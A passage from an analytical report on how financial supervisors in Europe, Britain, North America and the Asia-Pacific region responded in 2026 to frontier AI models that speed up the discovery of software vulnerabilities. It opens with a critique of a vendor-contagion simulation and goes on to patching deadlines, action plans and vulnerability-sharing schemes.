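The simulation begins with one compromised vendor. Each day until it installs a patch, the vendor may infect any other vendor that shares a customer with it. Compromised vendors may also damage the operations of the banks they serve, and this is more likely at banks that depend more on AI. Once a bank's impairment reaches 40%, it starts passing losses to the banks that have lent to it. A bank defaults when the losses passed to it exceed 94% of its capital. The outputs are the number of impaired banks,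 defaulting banks and affected customers, and the total loss.

| Vendor or vendors compromised | Banks impaired, out of 220 | Average loss (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| One of low importance | 12 | 0 |
| One of medium importance | 71 | 194 |
| One of the most important | 128 | 1,612 |
| The same, with patching twice as slow | 152 | 2,342 |
| Two of the most important | 187 | 3,021 |

These are averages over 20 runs, and individual runs vary a lot. When a single top vendor was compromised, about eight banks defaulted on average, and the loss exceeded about $3.1 trillion in the worst 5% of cases. When Leytes simulated compromising ten unimportant vendors at once, only about 27 banks were affected and the loss was close to zero. In the model, the importance of the vendors that fail matters much more than their number.

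Leytes concludes that supervisors should set firm limits on how long important vendors take to patch. But the importance of patching follows largely from how the model works. Its formula for the spread between vendors, borrowed from the study of epidemics, is

*R*₀ = *αk*/*γ*

*R*₀ is the number of vendors that the first compromised one would infect if all the others were still healthy. *α* is the daily chance of infecting a linked vendor (0.10), *k* is the average number of linked vendors (about 41) and *γ* is the daily chance of recovering (0.18). With these values, *R*₀ is 22.8, higher than the usual estimates for measles. Since *γ* represents patching, taking twice as long to patch doubles *R*₀. In the table, doubling the patching delay raises the number of impaired banks by only 19%, probably because most are already impaired, although Leytes expects the number to grow roughly in proportion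 to the delay. The loss rises by 45%.

The high *R*₀ also depends on the unlikely assumption that an attack can spread between two vendors, such as a fraud-screening company and a data company, just because the same bank buys from both. Leytes acknowledges that the real spread would depend on shared code and login systems. If *α* were 0.004, *R*₀ would be about 0.9 and most attacks would die out among the vendors, although an attack could still harm the first vendor's customers.

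The model also leaves out much of what worked in the Fedwire episode. Banks don't switch to another way of operating, the central bank doesn't lend, and a bank's impairment never falls in the published algorithm. These omissions raise the estimated losses. The main results leave out depositor withdrawals too, which lowers the estimates. When Leytes ran a version in which 0.5% of an impaired bank's customers withdrew their money each day, the loss in the worst cases rose by about 18%.

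Leytes trained a second program to pick out dangerous vendors in advance. It ranked a dangerous vendor above a safe one 82% of the time, but the artificial data also determined which vendors counted as dangerous, so the result doesn't show that the program would work on real companies.

Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells banks software for detecting fraud and money laundering and so belongs to the industry that the model describes. That is a reason to want an independent check, though strict patching deadlines and limits on concentration would also burden such companies. The artificial data are a more serious weakness. Leytes warns against treating any figure as a forecast for a real institution, so the 1.6 trillion dollars is not an estimate of the likely cost of an attack.

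The model is still useful for comparing assumptions, and its code is public. A supervisor could replace the invented links with real ones, add the fallbacks that banks actually have, and check whether the same vendors still rank as the most dangerous. The supervisor would need to know which banks use which suppliers and for what. European Union rules now require financial firms to report this information, but this reporting is at an early stage.

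## How British and euro-area supervisors review banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how financial firms manage technology risk and requires them to report their suppliers. In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) relied on DORA when it told the euro area's largest banks to write plans for dealing with frontier AI. British authorities also relied on existing rules, but they published a statement of what firms should be doing and did not ask for plans.

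### What DORA requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, makes a bank's board responsible for technology risk. The bank has to list its systems and the connections between them, work out which ones support critical functions, protect those, and practise recovering from an attack. It must also report major incidents to its supervisor and undergo tests, which for some large banks include simulated attacks.

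The detailed rules under the law require weekly automated scans of the systems behind critical functions, but let each bank set its own deadlines for installing patches. A bank that chose 30 days in 2025 might have followed the rules and still given attackers weeks to use a flaw. Supervisors can press such a bank to choose a shorter deadline without waiting for a new law.

DORA also gives EU authorities some power over the most important suppliers. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Officials can inspect these companies and recommend changes. They can penalise a company that withholds information, but not one that rejects a recommendation. As a last resort, bank supervisors can make banks stop using the supplier. If a bank runs its payment service in that supplier's cloud, leaving quickly could do more harm than the weakness that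 officials wanted fixed.

### From questions to a letter

The ECB began questioning banks in April. In late May it called them to a hastily arranged meeting about Mythos Preview and similar models, according to the Financial Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws*. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the board that runs the ECB's banking supervision, told the newspaper that attackers could perhaps work out a flaw from its patch in 30 minutes instead of weeks, so banks had to install patches much faster than was normal in the market. The 30 minutes was an impression, not a test result, but a bank that takes weeks to patch would be exposed even if attackers needed much longer than that.

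Euro-area banks had no access to Mythos Preview at the time. Elderson called that unfortunate but "not an excuse for inaction". The ECB also supervises the euro-area subsidiaries of American banks such as JPMorganChase, and he hoped banks with access would tell the others what they had learned. In *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, Pape (2026) noted that American regulators still had not set formal expectations.

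ActuIA's *AI & Banks* objected, correctly, that the ECB could demand plans and tests but could not give banks the model that finds the flaws. This limit mattered for banks that wanted to search their own code, but it mattered less for patching, since a bank doesn't need Mythos to install an update that Microsoft has already released.

In a speech on 3 June, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, Elderson (2026) explained why a supervisor of banks' finances was spending so much time on software. A bank can have plenty of capital and still be unable to operate. In 2023 ransomware hit the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets, and disrupted the settlement of trades in US government bonds. The bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations. Elderson said the ECB would next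 write to chief executives.

### What a plan has to contain

The ECB sent the letter on 7 July to the 110 banks it supervises directly, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Claudia Buch (2026), who chairs the supervisory board and wrote the letter, said that AI was speeding up and enlarging existing risks more than it was creating new ones. Each bank had to assess without delay how it was affected and submit an action plan by 31 October. The plan had to list concrete measures, with the staff, budget, person responsible and completion date for each. Buch also told banks to deal with the weaknesses that supervisors had already found in earlier inspections and tests.

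An annex lists six areas the plan should cover, four for the short term and two that will take longer. The last column of the table below applies them to the bank where a customer's payment to a plumber passed through six layers of old and new software.

| Area | What the ECB suggests | A possible step at that bank |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | List all technology, including outside components, and reduce what the internet can reach | Find the forgotten reporting tool |
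| Patching | Prepare for more patches and approve urgent ones quickly | Stop waiting for the weekly committee |
| Detection | Watch access logs and network traffic more closely | Set off an alarm when the core posts a payment that skipped the fraud checks |
| Management and suppliers | Check budgets, staffing, training and suppliers' readiness | Ask the maker of the payment gateway how fast it can issue patches |
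| Layered defences and old technology (longer term) | Divide the network, and replace unsupported systems or add controls around them | Let only the payment service reach the message queue |
| Recovery (longer term) | Practise for fast, widespread attacks and for supplier outages | Restore customers' accounts from a protected copy |

Banks have to report on all six areas, but Buch offered the specific steps "for consideration", so two complete plans could differ greatly in how useful they are to a supervisor. One might promise to speed up patching across the organisation, which gives the supervisor nothing definite to check. Another might promise to hire four testers to help cut the typical repair time for internet-facing systems from 20 days to three by March, and the supervisor could check in March whether the bank had done so.

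Buch's letter also suggests that banks start with the equipment and software that outsiders can reach, then turn to cloud systems and their own data centres, giving particular attention to critical internal systems and security tools. In August the three EU authorities that draft detailed rules for banks, insurers and markets made a similar request, for inventories that classify every asset by how critical and how exposed it is, according to PostTrade 360's *ESAs press financial firms to get ahead of frontier AI's cyber risks*.

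A ranking like this can place a machine too low. The forgotten reporting tool would come near the bottom because it is neither critical nor open to the internet, but an intruder could use it to put payments into the queue. Buch reminded banks that threats can also start inside the network. The simplest correction is to rank each machine at least as high as the most important system it can write to, which requires an inventory that records these connections.

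In the letter's paragraph on cryptography, Buch wrote that the move to post-quantum methods had to start now and promised a separate letter about it. Five months later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in current cryptography.

### Who judges the plans, and what can follow

Each bank sends its plan to its Joint Supervisory Team, a group of ECB and national supervisors who follow that bank all year. The team discusses the plan with the bank and monitors progress. The ECB also compares the plans to find common problems, and will share its conclusions with the banks. The ECB said in its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro-area finance ministers on 9 November, that it was assessing the plans and would pass on good practices.

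Buch's letter sets no penalty for a poor plan. Elderson said in his speech that the good practices the ECB points out are not legally binding, so a bank may comply with the law in another way that suits it better. Supervisors will therefore probably respond to a vague plan first with a difficult conversation and a request for a better plan.

If that fails, the ECB can issue a binding decision ordering a bank to correct a weakness. It can also require the bank to hold more capital, restrict some of its business, or impose fines. The ECB fined the Spanish bank Abanca 3.145 million euros for knowingly reporting a 2019 cyberattack late, and later charged it 187,650 euros for missing a deadline, set in a binding decision, to assess its climate risks. These are small sums for a bank of that size. Higher capital requirements would cost more. Extra capital doesn't repair software, but having to hold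 it gives a board a financial reason to get the repairs done.

In 2024 the ECB tested how 109 banks would cope with a severe cyberattack. By June 2026, Elderson said, the banks had addressed almost three-quarters of the resulting findings. That is progress, but more than a quarter were still unresolved about two years later. Some of these probably involve replacing large systems, which takes years.

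Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest annual review, in November, found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of banks and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores. The poor scores are more alarming than the 92%, because a careful examiner will find some deficiency at almost any large bank. The scores can't show whether the banks' action plans are working, since the banks had submitted those plans less than three weeks earlier.

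Supervisors can learn only so much from documents that a bank writes about itself. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, also uses short IT inspections. Inspectors can test a bank's claims even on a brief visit if they choose what to check. Suppose a bank reports that it has installed an urgent patch everywhere, and an inspector checks 20 servers at random. If 10% of the servers lack the patch, the inspector has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% lack it, the chance falls to 18%. A short inspection can therefore reveal a widespread patching failure, but it will probably miss an isolated one.

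### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published a warning and a longer report on the day Buch's letter went out. The ESRB monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole, and its members include central banks, supervisors and the European Commission. In its press release, the ESRB welcomed Buch's letter and promised to reassess the threat from frontier models every quarter.

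The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations. An authority that receives a recommendation must report what it has done or justify doing nothing, but a warning creates no such legal duty. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) is also "of a general nature", meaning that it isn't directed at one country or authority. It calls on all ESRB members to take the models into account in their own work. The warning doesn't require banks to do anything, but it can influence them through members that have power over banks. The ECB is one of these members and had already used its powers.

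The ESRB based the warning on three inequalities. Nearly all the leading developers are outside the EU, attackers gain from the models sooner than defenders do, and well-funded banks can adapt more easily than others. It expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, but only after several risky years. It wrote that there is currently no fully effective way to contain the danger.

The ESRB's most ambitious proposals concern access. It wants measures that give the EU and its member states timely access to new models, and it warns that serving only some countries or types of institution would fragment the single market in finance. But the developers and the governments that control exports are mostly American or Chinese. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the ESRB suggests that enforcing the EU's AI Act could help with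 some of its concerns. The Act applies when a company places a model on the EU market or people use the model's output there, so it seems a weak tool for obtaining a model that the company has decided not to offer.

Access to the strongest models was changing fast. The report describes Project Glasswing as effectively halted by American export controls, although the US government had lifted its order a week before publication.

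The other proposals are more practical. Boards should commit money and assign responsibility. Authorities should reflect the new threat in their tests and use the EU's existing arrangements for coordinating responses to major cyber incidents. For banks that can't afford their own specialists, the ESRB suggests extending the industry's cooperative schemes to the use of frontier models. This last idea looks the most useful for a small bank, because ten banks that run the same supplier's software could share one team to check what a model finds in it.

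The ESRB also noted that DORA's supplier registers may miss suppliers of suppliers and the open-source code inside a product, and that some firms don't have to keep a register. An authority that wanted to model contagion using real links would still need to fill gaps in the data.

The report illustrates the danger with three invented scenarios, without estimating how likely they are. In the mildest, criminals use frontier models mainly against small banks and cryptocurrency firms. Most banks lose little, one fails, and the wider system keeps working. The EU authorities for banks, insurers and markets agreed with the warning and asked national supervisors to reflect it in their work, according to ESMA's *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks*. They later said that a disruption could spread to the wider economy if it lasted several days or hit several institutions at once, according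 to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026). They set out to clarify what existing rules require rather than propose new ones, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

### Patches that banks can't write

In her letter, Buch holds banks "fully accountable" for risks from the technology they outsource. A bank can ask its suppliers how they are preparing and require faster patching in its contracts. But a medium-sized bank has little chance of getting Microsoft to change its release schedule, and it can't install a patch until the supplier releases one.

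By December, suppliers were also facing criticism. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported calls for authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies and to develop "quick and dirty" answers. Mosk found that software makers were repairing reported flaws about as quickly as before, which counts against part of the complaint, but the 2025 pace may no longer be fast enough.

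The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will give European authorities more direct power over software and hardware makers by requiring these companies to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. It becomes fully applicable in December 2027. Until then, supervisors can influence most software makers mainly through the banks that buy from them.

### Britain's statement of 15 May

The Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement about seven weeks before Buch wrote to banks. They wrote that frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost, and they expected firms that had neglected basic security to become increasingly exposed. They wanted firms to patch faster, control suppliers better and consider automated defences that can react as quickly as an AI-driven attack. They also wanted boards to understand the threat and managers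 to check whether their firm's insurance was adequate.

The FCA and its partners explained in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie still advised clients to take the statement seriously. Their *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules.

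Those rules require a British bank to identify its important services and set the longest disruption to each that it could tolerate. Since March 2025 it has also had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible circumstances. If a bank has set a one-day limit for batch payments, and attackers can now plausibly shut them down for three days, it falls short of this existing requirement. Regulators fined TSB for its failed migration without a specific law on migrations. Similarly, a bank that ignored the May statement could face difficult questions from regulators after a serious attack.

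The Bank of England published a further report on the risks on 7 July, the same day as the ESRB, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*.

### What the FCA learned from firms

The FCA then asked firms how they were using, testing and preparing for frontier models. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reported the results on 2 September. The FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience* summarises what firms said and turns their answers into questions for other firms, particularly small and medium-sized ones, to ask themselves. The FCA did not publish the number of firms, how it chose them or how many agreed with each point, so the document is better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are.

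Firms reported that the models were finding vulnerabilities faster than the firms could respond. In some cases experts rejected a substantial share of the findings, but enough real flaws remained to strain the teams that test and install repairs. Because models can chain minor flaws into a single attack, several firms had begun to rank flaws by the damage the whole attack could do, instead of relying on each flaw's separate score.

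Some firms started with a small trial to find out where their own process would get stuck, which seems sensible. If a bank scans one payment program and needs six weeks to check the results, it learns from a small trial that it shouldn't scan 50 programs the next month.

Firms also told the FCA that the value they got from AI depended less on the model than on the "harness", meaning the tools, permissions, checks and human experts around it. This is plausible for repairing flaws, because a stronger model can't shorten the wait for a committee to meet. It is less convincing for finding a way into systems, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra performed very differently on AISI's Zero Energy range. Firms that had used only one or two models would have had trouble noticing such a difference.

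### Required plans compared with existing expectations

A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* calls the ECB's letter a material escalation of what supervisors expect. British and euro-area supervisors ask banks to do much the same work, and the ECB listed the British statement and CMORG's guidance among its references. The two approaches differ in what the supervisor receives.

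| | Euro area | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Main step | Letter to the chief executives of 110 banks, 7 July | Public statement to regulated firms, 15 May |
| What each bank must submit | An action plan by 31 October | Nothing under the statement |
| Main rules behind it | DORA | Operational resilience rules |
| Follow-up | The bank's supervisory team monitors the plan | Continued monitoring and work with the industry |
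| Lessons for other firms | A comparison of all the plans | The FCA's review of several firms |

The ECB's method makes slow banks much easier to spot. A supervisor with 110 plans could see, for example, that 90 banks intend to patch exposed systems within a week and five haven't set a target. The British statement reached firms sooner and left them free to start with their worst problem. But British supervisors have to find slow banks in some other way, and may well have asked individual banks for plans in private.

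The ECB's exercise was slow, with the plans arriving almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Buch told banks to start on the most urgent work at once, so a well-run bank would not have waited for the deadline. But the banks that the exercise was meant to catch are the most likely to have waited.

### Does the paperwork delay repairs?

The people who can explain a bank's patching to a supervisor are often the people who do it. If a plan takes 300 hours to write and discuss, that is an hour and a half for each member of a security team of 200, but 50 hours each in a team of six, which takes everyone away from repairs for more than a working week. The ESRB's report lists dealings with regulators among the fixed costs that fall hardest on less well-equipped firms.

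The same report notes that banks have to test changes, assess their risks and keep records of them, which protects customers from faulty patches but can also slow an urgent defence. Buch asked for arrangements that allow quick repairs "while maintaining operational stability", and the two aims will sometimes conflict. Buch also asked boards to update their risk limits, including those related to more frequent patching. This could help if it leads boards to state, in line with CMORG's guidance, how much planned downtime they will accept.

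The ECB responded to the complaint about workload by postponing other work. It moved the deadline for its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It also offered to consider, bank by bank, changes to planned inspections and to the timetable for fixing less urgent findings from earlier reviews. This is a real concession, though many banks will be in the middle of carrying out their plans when the questionnaire is due.

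Elderson accepted that smaller banks find it harder to pay for security and that some rules could be simpler for them, but not at the expense of managing risk prudently. Much of what goes into a plan is work a bank needs to do anyway. For example, a bank can't patch its systems quickly without a complete list of them. Describing that work at length is wasteful, and supervisors could avoid some of it by asking for records the bank already keeps, such as the date it installed each urgent patch on each exposed machine.

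## How supervisors in North America and the Asia-Pacific region have responded

US officials first responded by talking to bank heads, whereas the ECB eventually asked its banks for written plans. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest US banks to an urgent closed-door meeting.

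Most of what outsiders know about Bessent and Powell's meeting with the largest banks comes from the press. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a law firm's memo, relies on reports by CNBC, the Financial Times and NBC News. According to those reports, the officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the danger and were defending their systems. The best official confirmation is *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), a speech that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave on 27 April and published on 1 May. She said that Bessent and Powell had convened the banks to discuss the model, and called such discussions "extremely beneficial". Neither the memo nor the speech mentions an instruction or a deadline.

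Sullivan & Cromwell had no doubt that the meeting grew out of Anthropic's earlier talks with the government about the model. That is an inference, but the timing supports it, since officials would have struggled to gather so many chief executives on the day of a surprise announcement. The firm advised companies to patch faster, check their suppliers, restrict access and improve detection, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

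### American supervision since April

Bowman's speech contains more questions than expectations. She asked how existing guidance on suppliers and models should apply to AI and said the Federal Reserve would keep considering how to supervise banks in response to Mythos and later models.

Ten days before Bowman spoke, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had jointly changed their guidance on model risk, which describes how a bank should check the calculations it relies on, such as a formula for deciding who gets a loan. The agencies clarified that the guidance doesn't cover generative AI or agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act on their own. Bowman said supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose.

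The guidance no longer gives examiners grounds to demand the checks designed for lending formulas, which removes a possible obstacle for a bank that wants to search its code with Mythos. But the agencies did not replace those checks with anything specific, and in late May American regulators still had no formal expectations about the new threat. Stanley (2026) wrote in June, in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, that regulators considered definitive guidance impractical because the technology was changing so fast, but that banks still had to face the risks.

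Much of the American discussion also concerned a different problem, how banks themselves use AI. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that examiners began asking about this in routine examinations in June. Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, names the OCC and the Federal Reserve as the agencies involved. A bank that used no AI would have had little to tell examiners, but an attacker with a frontier model could still break into it.

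Bowman did discuss attacks in her testimony to a House committee on 4 June. She began by listing her subjects as banking conditions, recent regulatory reforms and the path forward (Bowman, 2026). Crisanto and colleagues report that she also told Congress that frontier models had dramatically accelerated the discovery of vulnerabilities, including in banking.

By October, examiners' questions were more closely related to security. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced models. The questions included whether a bank used Chinese technology, whether it used AI agents in its defences, and whether it could control increasingly autonomous systems. The report relies on unnamed sources and does not identify the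 other two regulators, which were probably the OCC and the FDIC.

CrowdStrike had said that month that a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. That attack provides little evidence about whether a bank can safely run a Chinese model on its own computers, but the examiners' question matters to any bank that plans to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup.

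The OCC and the FDIC have otherwise said little in public. The only US entries in Crisanto and colleagues' September list of official responses are Bowman's speech and testimony. Both agencies can still act under existing law. In 2020, for example, after a data breach at Capital One the year before, the OCC fined the bank $80 million for managing risk poorly when it moved its systems to the cloud. Federal supervisors can also examine the companies that run small banks' core systems.

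Thomas Vartanian, who runs the Financial Technology & Cybersecurity Center, told Kutler and Weldon that banks will have to work out whether they need Mythos or something similar just to show a legally sufficient level of care. If he's right, a bank could be sued for not using a tool that no supervisor had required.

### How readily examiners should criticise

Bowman said in her speech that the Federal Reserve was shifting its attention to material financial risk and giving priority to problems that cause banks to fail. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of a bank, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator warned that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

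There is a decent case for Bowman's approach, because an examiner who raises 100 minor complaints takes up the time of the engineers who should be repairing the worst flaws. But a software flaw does no financial damage until somebody uses it. The forgotten reporting tool in the earlier example would look trivial in the bank's accounts until an intruder used it to post payments. The new approach should do little harm if examiners treat slow patching of any system that moves money as "material", but they will be too late if they wait for signs of a loss.

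State officials have generally wanted more oversight. State attorneys general want Congress to increase it, while federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, takes a middle position, arguing that examiners have tools they can use without new rules.

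New York's Department of Financial Services acted earlier than most supervisors, publishing guidance on 21 May on what the firms it regulates should consider when the cyber threat is unusually high. According to Crisanto and colleagues, such periods include the release of frontier models that materially change the risk. The guidance covers how to give attackers fewer openings, detect threats and recover from attacks. New York has had binding cybersecurity rules for financial firms since 2017, so a firm that ignored the guidance might struggle to show that it was following them.

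In September the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks by number, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Most of the very largest are national banks under the OCC. Examiners could therefore use the material at many community banks, but like the June questions, it mainly concerns the AI a bank uses.

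### The Gold Eagle clearing house

The American government's most ambitious step is Gold Eagle, a clearing house for vulnerabilities. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form it, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure taking part voluntarily. The White House announced the launch on 14 July, 42 days after the order.

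Under the order, the clearing house should find and confirm flaws, coordinate scanning to avoid duplicate work, and set priorities for repairs and patch distribution. Suppose 20 banks each scan the same batch-payment program and find the same 100 possible flaws. If checking each one takes half a day, the banks spend 1,000 working days in total, while a single shared check would take 50. The clearing house could then send the confirmed flaws to the software company and tell all 20 banks which patches to install first.

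Geller (2026) writes in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that vulnerability reports go through VINCE, an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute's coordination centre has long connected people who find flaws with software makers. Experts doubted that the centre had enough analysts and called the government's promises overblown, but they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

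Their doubt about staff seems justified, since Anthropic's scan of open-source projects alone had produced about 23,000 possible flaws by late May.

There is good evidence that Gold Eagle opened, but much less about what it has achieved. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said the clearing house had already begun receiving and ranking vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* also described it as operating. On 3 September, *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) listed it among companies' new options for sharing the vulnerabilities they find. None of these accounts shows that a bank repaired a flaw sooner because of it.

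It was also unclear at first who ran Gold Eagle. The Record placed it in the Treasury, while *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War manage it jointly. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the government had not specified at the launch which agency would handle daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. Two weeks later, Mayer Brown (2026) still considered key questions unresolved.

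Data protection matters because a list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to a thief. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the director of the National Security Agency among the officials who make up the clearing house. The agency protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so foreign banks and software makers may hesitate to give it details of flaws.

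American banks may hesitate to report vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle because doing so could expose them to regulators or lawsuits, a cybersecurity lawyer warned, according to Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*. If a bank reports a flaw it has known about for six months, a supervisor might reasonably ask why it waited. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, the scheme's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share their findings.

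Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests that bank regulators may refer to Gold Eagle in future guidance. That would put some pressure on banks to take part, but it could also confirm their fear that anything they report will reach an examiner. A sensible compromise would be for supervisors to promise not to hold a prompt report against a bank, while remaining free to punish a long delay in repairing the reported flaw.

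The same executive order directs CISA to help community banks and other small operators get defensive tools, including the strongest models "where appropriate". It also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days after the order, however, the government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

### How Canada's private warning became public

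Canadian bank executives met regulators in early April, shortly after the American meeting. On 29 April the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, emailed their chief technology, information security and risk officers. OSFI warned that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", and set out practices for finding and reducing risks faster. These were based on its existing guidance.

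The public learned of the email in July, when Reuters obtained it through an access-to-information request. Officials had blacked out parts of it, so some of the recommendations remain secret. *Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (Balu, 2026) reports that Reuters sent OSFI questions the week before publishing its story. On Monday 13 July, OSFI posted a public bulletin on generative and agentic AI. The sequence suggests the questions hastened publication, but OSFI may have been planning the bulletin anyway.

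By September OSFI had also published a bulletin on frontier AI. Crisanto and colleagues report that OSFI expects boards and senior managers to receive timely information they can act on, covering how faster threats could affect the firm's ability to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. The April email had gone to technology and risk specialists, who may have needed their boards' support to spend money or interrupt services.

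The 75-day gap between the email and the July bulletin was a problem because a supplier that writes payment software for Canadian banks was probably not on the mailing list, even though the banks depended on it for patches. OSFI may have had a good reason to withhold details of particular weaknesses, but publishing its advice to patch faster would have helped attackers little.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* that regulators don't usually name products. OSFI told Reuters that it takes a "technology-neutral" approach and focuses on how firms manage risk. Naming Mythos in its email to banks probably helped busy executives see why the warning was urgent. But a general rule stays relevant for longer, and Anthropic had already replaced Mythos Preview with a newer model by the time the email became public.

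### Australia's letters and checklist

On 30 April, a day after OSFI's email, the Australian supervisor APRA published a letter on AI to the firms it supervises. APRA warned that models such as Mythos could help criminals find vulnerabilities, and said it expected attacks to become more likely, faster and larger.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates how financial firms behave, followed with an open letter on 8 May. According to Crisanto and colleagues, ASIC told firms to patch faster, expose fewer systems to attackers and test whether their main controls still worked. It wanted each firm's measures to be proportionate to its size and complexity, but also demonstrably effective. The requirement to show effectiveness is useful because a small firm could otherwise treat proportionality as a reason to do very little.

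In a speech on 24 June, APRA board member Therese McCarthy Hockey called for more urgency. APRA also encouraged organisations with early access to frontier models to share vulnerability information and defensive lessons with other firms. It was already worried about sovereign access risk, and if only a few Australian firms have access to a model, the others depend on them for this information.

APRA and ASIC then held industry roundtables, which covered shared risks such as dependence on the same suppliers. In August they published the lessons in *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed*, which includes a preparedness checklist for boards and executives. A checklist gives directors who aren't engineers a place to start, though ticking a box for fast patching proves little without supporting records.

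Older and stricter rules support these letters. Under APRA's information security standard, in force since 2019, a bank must tell APRA within ten business days of discovering a material weakness in its controls that it doesn't expect to fix promptly. A bank that searches its old systems with a frontier model could easily find one. APRA has also been willing to impose financial costs, as in 2023, when it made the health insurer Medibank hold an extra 250 million Australian dollars of capital after a large data theft.

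### Task forces in Hong Kong, Singapore and Japan

Hong Kong, Singapore and Japan all set up groups in which officials and private firms work on the threat together. The table is based on the account by Crisanto and colleagues.

| | Hong Kong | Singapore | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead authority | Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) | Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Financial Services Agency (FSA) |
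| Other members | Public and private experts | Association of Banks in Singapore | Central bank, government agencies, financial and technology firms |
| What members share | Intelligence about threats | Ways to use AI in cyber defence | Their understanding of the threat |
| Main purpose | A coordinated response across the sector | Better defences and new guidance | A common view of what frontier AI changes |
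| Official document | HKMA circular to banks, 2 June | Announcement of the task force, 28 July | Joint request to financial firms, 22 May |

Japan was the first to respond. On 24 April, Satsuki Katayama, the minister for finance and financial services, said the FSA had convened a public-private meeting with the finance ministry and the Bank of Japan. She called for faster patching and better preparation for incidents. Four weeks later, the FSA and the Bank of Japan formally asked financial firms to take short-term measures against the changing threat. During the PHP emergency in October, several Japanese banks shut down services while they made repairs. The authorities had asked them to prepare for this kind of choice, but nobody has shown that the request influenced their decisions.

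In its June circular, the HKMA told banks to review their defences on the assumption that frontier models let attackers work at machine speed and scale. It wanted them to include AI-driven attacks in their resilience planning and improve their ability to recover. The HKMA is also developing a new testing framework with the industry.

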